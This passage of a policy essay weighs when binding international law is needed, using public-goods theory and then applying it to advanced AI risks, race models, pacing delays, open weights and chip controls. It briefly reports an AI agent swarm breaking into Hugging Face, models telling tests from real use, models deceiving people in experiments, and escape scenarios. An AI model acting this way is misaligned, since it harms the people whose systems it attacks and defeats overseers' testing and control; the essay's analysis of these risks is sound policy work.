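For a "weakest link" good, the result depends on the state that does least. If the four precautions achieve nothing until all are in place, and then avert harm of 32 in each state, a state that abstains while the other three act gives up 22. It needs to know that the others will act and to have the means to do its own part, but it doesn't need to be threatened.

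Rich countries had eliminated smallpox at home but had to keep vaccinating while it survived abroad. Barrett reports that eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year for about $98 million in international assistance, a return of 459 to 1 at a discount rate of 3 percent. The affected countries themselves spent about twice as much as the international assistance, and including their spending would still leave a return of roughly 150 to 1.

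Even so, the programme nearly failed. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) voted at the World Health Assembly to make about a third of the outside money compulsory, but governments gave little beyond that. A pause in Sudan's long civil war may also have been essential, and the WHO had no power to bring one about.

Barrett thinks a treaty may be the wrong instrument for eradicating a disease, because it binds only the states that join and eradication requires every state to take part. Law can still help by raising money and requiring states to report outbreaks. It would need to do more if the last infected country gained too little from eliminating the disease, because that country would again face a prisoners' dilemma.

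### Where the total counts

Greenhouse gases warm the planet equally wherever they come from, so limiting climate change is an "aggregate effort" good. Each state has reason to make the cheapest cuts for its own benefit and then stop. Its cuts may raise emissions elsewhere, because industry can move to countries without limits. Aggregate effort goods need international law the most. A treaty has to set each state's share, bring in the main polluters and penalize free-riding.

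The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did only the first of these things properly. It set limits for 38 of the wealthiest countries and none for more than 150 others. The United States refused to ratify it, Australia stayed out until 2007, and Canada ratified it but announced its withdrawal in 2011. The other parties went ahead without the United States, as the three remaining states would in the example. Barrett faulted the treaty for giving states almost no incentive to comply.

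It is debatable how much of this was due to bad drafting. Barrett contrasts Kyoto with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with non-members. Anomaly replies that the chemicals that damage the ozone layer had cheap substitutes, while fossil fuels did not. If he is right, even a better-designed climate treaty would have had trouble attracting members, because countries were much more tempted to stay out.

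### Agreeing not to do something

Barrett uses the term "mutual restraint" for agreements on what states should not do. Each state may prefer to carry on while all the others hold back. Nuclear treaties are the best-known examples, but an older agreement on fur seals shows more simply how such agreements work.

In the early twentieth century, hunters in the North Pacific were killing seals at sea faster than the herds could recover. The high seas were open to everyone, so a country that held back only left more seals for the others. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada, signed a treaty banning seal hunting at sea. The Americans and Russians controlled the main breeding islands and could still take seals there, so they gave Japan and Canada a share of the skins. All four also closed their markets to illegally taken skins. The herds recovered under this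 treaty, which defined a forbidden act, compensated the states that gave up most and made cheating less profitable.

States find it much harder to agree on restraint when they disagree about whether the activity is bad. *Why Cooperate?* suggests that global bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement could count as public goods. Anomaly objects that many people have no informed opinion on these subjects, and that the idea of a public good works best for outcomes that people value whatever their moral views. UN negotiations ran into this problem when governments could not agree on whether a cloning treaty should also ban medical uses, and in 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration.

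### Agreeing on a standard

In a coordination problem, every state wants to do what the others do. Sweden decided on its own to switch to driving on the right in 1967, to reduce accidents involving traffic from neighbouring countries. Aviation needs more organisation. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, pilots on international flights must speak English or the local language of the country they fly to, and air traffic controllers must speak both, so pilots and controllers always share a language.

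An airline gains nothing by sending pilots who cannot talk to the control tower, so rules that set a common standard for communication need little enforcement. The main task is to choose a standard and publish it. Law may also help when everyone uses a poor standard and no state wants to change first.

### What binding law adds to a promise

If a rule has to impose a loss of more than 2 on a government that breaches it, a binding treaty can do this in several ways. The most general is through reputation, because a government that breaks one treaty gives others reason to doubt that it will keep the rest. In the nineteenth century the United States often broke its treaties with Native American nations and tried to present those treaties as different in kind from its treaties with European states, which suggests that it feared for its reputation.

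Breaking a treaty also exposes a state to countermeasures, which breaking a non-binding promise does not. A treaty can also change domestic politics, because a government that has passed a statute to carry it out must usually go back to the legislature to repeal that statute, and by then officials and companies may have an interest in keeping it. If the treaty gives a court or panel the power to interpret it, the parties can argue about what the text means without renegotiating the whole agreement.

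Political scientists call an international agreement "hard" law when it is legally binding, precise, and interpreted and applied by an outside body. A treaty can be legally binding yet so vague or so poorly supervised that it constrains a government no more than a non-binding declaration would.

Guzman finds it puzzling that states so often leave monitoring and dispute settlement out of their agreements, since this makes their promises less credible. One reason may be that penalties between states tend to be wasteful. A fine within one country moves money from the offender to the treasury, but a trade restriction usually hurts both sides. Barrett notes that a country facing a complaint in the World Trade Organization often files one in return, and enforcement can increase the protectionism it is meant to prevent. Tougher penalties deter more breaches, but they do more harm to everyone when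 a breach still occurs, so governments that expect some breaches may reasonably choose weaker penalties.

### When soft law does better

Governments can agree on soft law more quickly because they do not have to ratify it. They also give up less sovereignty, meaning their freedom to decide for themselves, and they can revise soft law as they learn, which matters most when nobody yet knows what the right rule is.

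A precise, binding rule can fail to cover a new danger, as happened when the lung disease SARS broke out in 2002 and 2003. The WHO's International Health Regulations bound China, but they required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Chinese authorities therefore didn't breach this duty when they kept the new disease secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. States adopted much broader regulations in 2005. A guideline would have been easier to update before the outbreak, although the authorities might have ignored it.

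Non-binding texts can also have effects that their signatories did not expect. In 1975, the Soviet Union and 34 other states endorsed respect for human rights in the Helsinki Final Act, which they had deliberately kept non-binding. The next year, dissidents in Moscow formed a group to monitor whether the Soviet government was complying with it. American negotiators had underestimated how much the text would matter.

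Soft law suits coordination problems, where states have little reason to cheat. It is less reliable in a prisoners' dilemma, because each state still gains by abstaining after everyone has promised to act. It could be enough in the four-state example if the public embarrassment of breaking a promise outweighed a government's gain of 2 from abstaining. If that gain were 20, a declaration would probably achieve very little.

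### States that refuse

Because treaties depend on consent, any state can refuse to join, and the states whose participation matters most may have the strongest reasons to refuse. A major polluter has more to give up than a small island state. Each refusal also gives the undecided states more bargaining power. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not enter into force without Russia, and the parties had to weaken its terms to keep enough countries in.

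Some scholars conclude that international law should rely less on consent, for example by letting international institutions make binding rules by majority vote. In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) looked for such a shift in competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism, and found that international law there had kept much of its consensual character. But states were increasingly going around it, through informal bodies and unilateral action, and powerful states often had much more say in these arrangements than others.

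In September 2001 only a handful of states had ratified a treaty on the financing of terrorism, so the UN Security Council ordered all states to make such financing a crime. Meanwhile the Financial Action Task Force, an informal body set up by the G7 governments in 1989, was publishing standards and naming countries that fell short. Its standards are not legally binding, but banks treat the named countries as risky, and governments often change their laws to get off the list. In a *Comment* on Krisch's article, Benvenisti and Downs worry that informal bodies serve a few powerful states.

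There are milder ways to deal with reluctant states. Under the WHO's constitution, health regulations bind every member that does not explicitly reject them. Other states can also pay a government to join, or restrict trade with it if it refuses. Each state still makes the final choice, but these methods make refusing harder or less attractive.

Majority voting would solve more of the problem, but it raises the question of who has the right to decide. Barrett points out that peoples want different things and that there is no ideal way to combine their preferences, so a world government would inevitably favour some groups over others. Krisch has some sympathy with the case for overriding consent but considers it one-sided, because it neglects the question of which decisions should be made at which level.

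The objection to requiring states' consent is stronger for some goods than for others. For aggregate-effort goods, which depend on states' combined contributions, a single large state can spoil the result by refusing, which makes consent look like the obstacle. For single-best-effort goods, such as diverting an asteroid, one state's action can be enough. That state might go ahead without asking the others, and a rule requiring their consent would protect them.

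### The conditions

The case for binding international law is strong when all of the following are true:

- Conduct in one state can cause serious harm in others.
- National incentives fall short, as when a precaution costs a state 10 and saves it only 8 at home. Coordination problems usually fail this test, and a published standard is enough for them.
- Other states' conduct matters because no state can adequately protect itself with its own measures, as country C could with the toys.
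- States can write down a rule and check whether others follow it. If they detect only half of all breaches, the penalty in the example has to exceed 4 instead of 2. If they cannot yet agree on what to forbid or require, soft law is usually a better start.
- The gain exceeds the cost in sovereignty and flexibility. If each precaution averted harm of only 3 in each state, full cooperation would bring each of the four a gain of 2, and a treaty that cost each of them 3 to negotiate, inspect and live with would leave them worse off.

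## Why might advanced AI strengthen the case for international rules?

Advanced AI meets one condition for binding international law, because a developer in one country can seriously harm people in others. A country can stop toxic toys at its ports, but its residents can reach a foreign model over the internet, and so can anyone abroad who wants to attack that country.

Chesterman predicted in 2021 that harmful AI systems would not stay within one jurisdiction, and that some might be impossible to link to any jurisdiction. Cybersecurity already had this problem. He expected differences between national rules to hinder regulation, and the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI to make this worse. But he thought industry standards, which change faster than laws, could deal with many risks. States would have to agree on "red lines" only for a few activities, most obviously weaponised or uncontainable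 AI, because he did not trust companies to hold back by themselves.

OpenAI took less than two weeks to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. An agent running on a copied model and rented servers would be harder to trace.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, names four problems that are harder to solve without strong international coordination: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, governments' uneven capacity to regulate, and incompatible national standards. It also lists drawbacks of coordination: states give up some sovereignty, try out fewer kinds of regulation, and may negotiate for years with governments that want different things. The report makes no policy recommendations and leaves open where coordination is required.

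There is little sign so far that the leading developers are moving to places with looser rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco although California now regulates them, and a company that moved would still come under EU law if it sold to Europeans. A more immediate problem is that most governments cannot test an advanced model themselves and have to rely on what the developer or a foreign institute tells them.

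### Cyberattacks

AI already helps people attack computers. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute, models managed only apprentice-level work in 2023, but in 2025 they began to complete tasks that usually require a person with ten years' experience.

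If five models are good enough to help with an attack and four of them refuse, the attacker can use the fifth. Safeguards against misuse are therefore a "weakest link" good, like the eradication of smallpox. Countries with smallpox had a reason to act because they suffered from it, but the country that hosts the fifth model may lose very little if the victims live elsewhere, so it may need pressure or payment to act.

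On the other hand, country C can do a lot to protect itself. It can make hospitals update their software and keep backups. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and when a software company fixes a flaw, its customers everywhere benefit. Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. If defenders do, states may need little more than a fast way to warn each other.

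### Biological weapons

Models now outperform PhD-level experts at planning and troubleshooting experiments, according to AISI. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon.

This is also a weakest-link problem, but C is much less able to protect itself against a new infectious disease than against a computer attack. Governments have a stronger incentive to act, though. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so a government that counted only American deaths would ignore about 96 percent of the harm from a pandemic that spread evenly. Even the remaining 4 percent could be millions of people, which is reason enough to require safeguards at home. Like the state in the earlier example that spends 10 to save itself 12, such a government would act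 without a treaty, but it would still need other countries to act too.

The main doubt is how much AI advice helps people make weapons. They also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and Bengio and colleagues find it hard to say how far these needs still hold people back. Even if a model troubleshoots better than experts, a beginner may not be able to follow its instructions. Governments can also make materials and equipment harder to get, whatever they do about AI.

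### Loss of control

In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. Models were also distinguishing tests from real use more often, so a test could miss a dangerous ability.

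In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by the head of one AI company, and Amodei says the real attack injured nobody and did minimal economic damage.

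Strict American rules would not protect Americans from a system that escaped from a careless developer in China, and the same is true in reverse. If one escape is enough to cause a catastrophe, every developer of sufficiently capable AI has to be careful. Control is then a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer, and this gives the United States and China a strong reason to agree on limits.

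But Amodei also expects advanced AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right, one careful developer with a strong enough model might protect everyone, as one state could by diverting an asteroid. A rule that slowed this developer would then make the world less safe. Whether states should restrain all developers or help a careful one stay ahead depends largely on how well such defences would work, which has not yet been tested in practice.

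### Jobs, dependence and shared faults

Most effects of widespread AI use are easier for one country to handle. Economists disagree about how many jobs AI will eliminate, but a government can retrain workers or change its taxes whatever its neighbours do. It can also limit AI in schools if it fears that pupils will stop thinking for themselves.

Shared faults pose a different problem, because hospitals, banks and schools in many countries rely on a small number of models. Developers in the United States and China produced almost nine-tenths of the notable new models in 2024. If one widely used model has a flaw, services in dozens of countries can fail together. Country C can require its hospitals to have an alternative, but it can't inspect a model that a company in Country A keeps secret. A common format for reporting faults would help, and no state would gain much by refusing to use it.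 Agreeing on a format is more like agreeing on a common language for pilots than dividing up emission cuts, so soft law might be enough.

### A model of the race

Competition may lead developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

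A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', a team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the reduction adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is above 1.

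With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team's expected result is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety. This is the prisoners' dilemma again, and a rule that bound both teams would make both better off.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

| What teams know about capability | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
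|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every row of the table. Adding teams makes it more dangerous in these rows, but not always. For example, if teams know only their own capability, *µ* is 5 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

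The race to build advanced AI is safest when nobody knows who is ahead. This makes a treaty harder to design, because states will want to inspect each other's laboratories before they trust an agreement. Inspectors might avoid the problem by checking each side's precautions without revealing how close it is to the next breakthrough.

The model makes the strong assumptions that one team wins everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. So far, several companies have released AI systems of similar ability within months of each other, and none has won outright. The model also leaves out the losses of everyone outside the race, and including them would strengthen the case for a binding rule.

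Safety may also help a company to compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract good staff and rivals copy them to keep up. He says that other companies become much more interested in a practice once a few job candidates have turned them down for lacking it. But he accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is very real. Bengio and colleagues note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work in the long run is limited.

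Many employees of AI companies doubt that voluntary restraint is enough. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed down on its own, at least in part, by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to protect its files from theft. No security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if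 necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where Lifland works, used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

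Other measures would have larger effects in the same kind of model. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) looked at a 15 percent cap, starting in January 2027, on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

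| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap | Rapid self-improvement of AI (an "intelligence explosion") | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

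The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean belong to the project, so the estimates are not independent. The project also favours an international slowdown.

Anthropic's delay is evidence that a company can give up several weeks in a close race without a law requiring it. A strict prisoners' dilemma would not predict this, although Anthropic also had something to gain, since it does not want its model stolen. OpenAI had paused too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced it to stop training models for a time, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

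The figure of two to three days does not show that restraint by one company is pointless. Anthropic delayed one stage of its work while its research continued, so we can't infer from the figure what a complete stop would achieve. The figure also excludes any gains in security and alignment, which were the reasons for the delay, and does not measure how much rivals would do to catch up.

The estimate does suggest that a delay of this kind gives everyone else very little extra time. The delay also lasts only as long as Anthropic chooses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A national law could provide this for companies in one country. Whether that would be enough depends partly on how far ahead those companies are of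 everyone else.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Amodei gave a similar estimate, writing that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

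Test scores can make the gap look even smaller. The best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). This is consistent with a lag of several months, because a difference in test scores doesn't measure how long a rival needs to catch up.

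If American developers needed six more months to make their models safe, the United States could perhaps require the delay by law and still be ahead of China. But Amodei wrote in September that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and that is longer than the lead he describes. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and that an agreement with China is therefore likely to be essential. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but relies on it much less. The need for a treaty depends heavily on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and the two disagree about that.

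The calculation may exaggerate the risk of slowing down alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that American restraint would slow Chinese companies too. These companies would have less advanced technology to steal and weaker American models to use for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A leading country can therefore slow down for longer than its measured lead suggests, but nobody has measured how much longer.

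### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that offers a model only through its own website can repair the model or switch it off. It loses this control when it publishes the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and uses to produce its answers. Anyone can then download and copy the weights and run the model on their own computers. Suppose a company in country A publishes a model's weights, and country C later discovers that the model can help make a weapon. Country A's government can order the company to delete its files, but copies may already be on thousands of computers in other countries.

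Users of an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate filters that check questions and answers, and a user can leave them out. Others come from the model's training, and a user can often undo them by training the model further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends testing what such a model could do after someone has retrained it to cause harm.

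A government that lets a company publish an advanced model's weights makes that decision for every other country as well. The benefits also cross borders. Researchers can study an open model closely, companies with little money can build on it, and a country without a developer of its own becomes less dependent on a few foreign ones. A global ban on publishing weights would protect such a country from some dangers but also take away these advantages.

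Keeping the most capable models closed buys only a limited amount of time:

- Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its general index of capability.
- On hacking, the lag was four to seven months in summer 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

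If a closed model can first carry out a new kind of attack in January, an open one may be able to do it by summer. The British institute warned that defenders have less time to prepare as the lag between closed and open models shortens, according to the technology site The Decoder.

British and American government institutes got less alarming results when they jointly examined Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found it far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, one of the open models in the British comparison, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The results may be compatible, because when AI improves quickly, a model only a few months behind can be much weaker.

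### Too fast to wait, too fast to write

Governments often regulate a product after it has hurt someone. That works fairly well for toys, because shops can take them back and the next batch can be made safer. Waiting is riskier if the first serious accident could be very large, or if nobody can reverse its cause. For example, a government cannot recall an AI model's weights once they have been published.

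Warnings may also arrive late. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly while evidence about its dangers accumulates slowly, so governments have to choose between acting on weak evidence and leaving people exposed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observes that models could barely write a sensible line of code four years ago and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He wrote in September that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

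Acting early also has risks. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023, when some people called for one, would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. A treaty from that year might have set rules for problems that turned out to be minor and failed to cover the behaviour of AI agents at all.

The speed of AI progress is a reason to want international rules and also a reason to doubt that states can write them in time. Major national laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and carry out, and a treaty must also be ratified. By the time it enters into force, its technical terms may be out of date. Many current rules, including the EU's and California's, use a threshold for training computing power to determine which models they cover. Developers have since found ways to get better results by using more computing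 power when a model answers a question, so it can become more capable without crossing the threshold.

A treaty cannot simply require models to be safe. According to Bengio and colleagues, scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular kind of harmful behaviour. Engineers in older industries often have to meet a numerical standard for reliability, but AI inspectors have no equivalent standard to apply. States could still write rules about conduct, such as requiring developers to test models before release or to guard a model's files. Clear, checkable rules are therefore possible for some duties but not for others.

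### If the extreme risks are small

Some of the most alarming claims about AI have weak support. In their report, Bengio and colleagues say that evidence on future dangers relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory, while harms such as fake images and software vulnerabilities are much better documented. Models have deceived people in experiments, but they may not behave the same way in ordinary use. Progress could also slow before 2030, although it has been very fast since the report appeared.

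The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", and that even very capable models will change society only over decades, as people and organisations adapt to them. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build AI. Their argument is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because attackers can use a new model without waiting for hospitals or ministries to reorganise.

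If extreme risks are negligible, the case for an international rule that slows all developers is very weak. The rule would delay useful medicines and software, and every state would give up some control over an important industry. As in the four-state example, a treaty against a small harm can leave its members worse off.

Less demanding forms of cooperation would still be worthwhile. Criminals already use AI across borders, so governments would gain from warning each other about new methods of attack. Countries that cannot test models themselves would benefit from seeing others' test results, and developers would save money if different countries accepted the same test. A common system for reporting faults would be useful even if the worst fault only closed banks for a day. States could do much of this through soft law.

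Even a small risk may justify a burdensome precaution. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills a billion people, the expected loss is one million lives, and a treaty that halved the risk would save 500,000 on average. If the true chance is one in a million, the same treaty would save 500 lives on average, and governments could probably save more people by putting the effort elsewhere. Nobody can yet measure the chance well enough to choose between these two estimates of it.

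## Could a few countries' laws, or small groups of states, be enough?

States might be able to control most of the risk from advanced AI without a global treaty. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models. Nearly all of them are headquartered in two countries, and most of their chips come from one manufacturer in Taiwan. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from power stations, cars and farms in every country. A handful of governments could write rules for these AI companies long before 193 could agree on a treaty, and could correct mistakes in those rules sooner.

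### Laws where the developers are

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University, attributes 50 of the notable AI models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and 5 to South Korea. All of Europe produced two. The list is a manual selection and not a census, but the hardware is just as unevenly spread:

- About 72 percent of the AI computing power that companies and governments have acquired since 2022 is in the United States, and about 10 percent is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.
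- Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, as Epoch AI calculated from chip purchases.
- One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Nvidia, an American company that designs chips, accounts for over 60 percent of total computing power.
- Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei will probably produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

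A host state has powers over a developer that no other government has. Its inspectors can enter the company's offices, and its laws can cover training and internal tests before anyone abroad has used the model. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Congress could settle that question for American companies with one statute. If the United States and China both required developers to test models and guard their files, their laws would cover about four-fifths of the models on Stanford's list.

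But neither government has to do this. In the United States, only individual states have passed laws on advanced AI. China has strict, binding AI rules. But according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington, these rules were mainly meant to control information, and officials had already relaxed some of them to help industry.

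If one host declines to regulate, the other's law still does a lot to prevent accidents. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of letting a dangerous system escape. The chance of at least one escape per year is then about 9.6 percent. If nine of them are bound by a law that makes escape impossible, the chance falls to 1 percent. The law does much less against misuse, because criminals can turn to the tenth developer's model unless it is much weaker than the others' models.

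The tenth developer may also win customers from rivals under stricter laws, which gives those rivals' governments a reason to loosen their laws. A host state receives much of the profit from its developers, which gives it another reason to regulate too little.

### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow a foreign law in places where it doesn't apply. In 2023 Apple fitted USB-C charging ports to its new iPhones worldwide, after the EU made them compulsory for new phones in Europe from the end of 2024. A separate iPhone for Europe would have made little commercial sense. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect" in 2012.

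Companies will follow an EU rule worldwide only if the European market is too valuable to leave, the EU can enforce the rule, and making one product for everyone is cheaper than making two. Foreign governments may then copy the rule, often with support from companies that already comply and want their competitors to do the same.

The effect is not automatic. When the EU's data-protection regulation took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights under it to customers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which kept them out of the regulation's reach.

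AI companies may follow a country's rule worldwide or only in that country, depending on what the rule covers. Training a leading model costs too much to do separately for Europe, so a European duty to test the model before release should benefit customers everywhere. A company can much more easily change a filter or switch off a feature in one country. Some can also withhold a model from Europeans, as Meta did when its Llama 4 licence excluded people and companies based in the EU.

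There is some evidence of a Brussels effect in AI, but it is hard to know how much the companies would do without the EU. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which explains how to meet the Act's duties on systemic risk, but Meta refused. The signatories sell largely the same models in Europe and elsewhere, so other customers probably benefit from the risk assessments. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act was law, and California now requires such frameworks as well.

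Few governments have copied the Act's strictest parts. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, only South Korea had joined the EU in requiring providers across the economy to assess risk.

The EU has less influence over a developer that earns little there. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The company maintained that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of its models.

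Even a strong Brussels effect would leave most of the world living under rules it had no part in writing. A hospital in Kenya may be safer because of the AI Act, but Kenya has no vote on whether the EU weakens the Act.

### American control over chips

The United States has a more forceful way to influence AI abroad. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later.

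The controls also apply to many chips made in foreign factories. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit trade, says they cover advanced chips produced with American inputs and technology. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan. TSMC uses American machines and software, so American law can treat the chip as a product of American technology and require a licence. US officials cannot raid a factory in Taiwan, but they can cut a foreign company off from American technology, which every leading chipmaker needs.

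In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a much broader system. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the system controlled who could import advanced chips, how many, where they could use them and how they had to secure them. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before most of its requirements took effect. Such a system could make data centres in dozens of countries follow American safety rules without a treaty, but those countries would have little say in the rules.

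### How many chips reach China anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of China's total. The researchers are 90 percent confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

They estimated the number in two ways. Indictments and press investigations described almost 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing, and adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised this to about 530,000. They also multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the likely volume of each, which gave about 700,000. They combined the two results.

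Both methods involve a good deal of guesswork. If investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling, 300,000 known chips imply a total of 375,000. If they detect only 10 percent, the total is 3 million, before any correction for false allegations. Almost nine-tenths of the known chips also come from two cases:

- US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion to a front company. They have specifically alleged that servers worth $510 million reached China.
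- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 may not have gone to China.

Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS found smaller flows, including 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It says its figures are almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in public documents.

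According to Quartz, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had consistently said there was no evidence that its chips were being diverted to China, and a senior official at the US Commerce Department contradicted him. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into the country (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. The remaining dispute is over the scale of the smuggling and Nvidia's responsibility for it.

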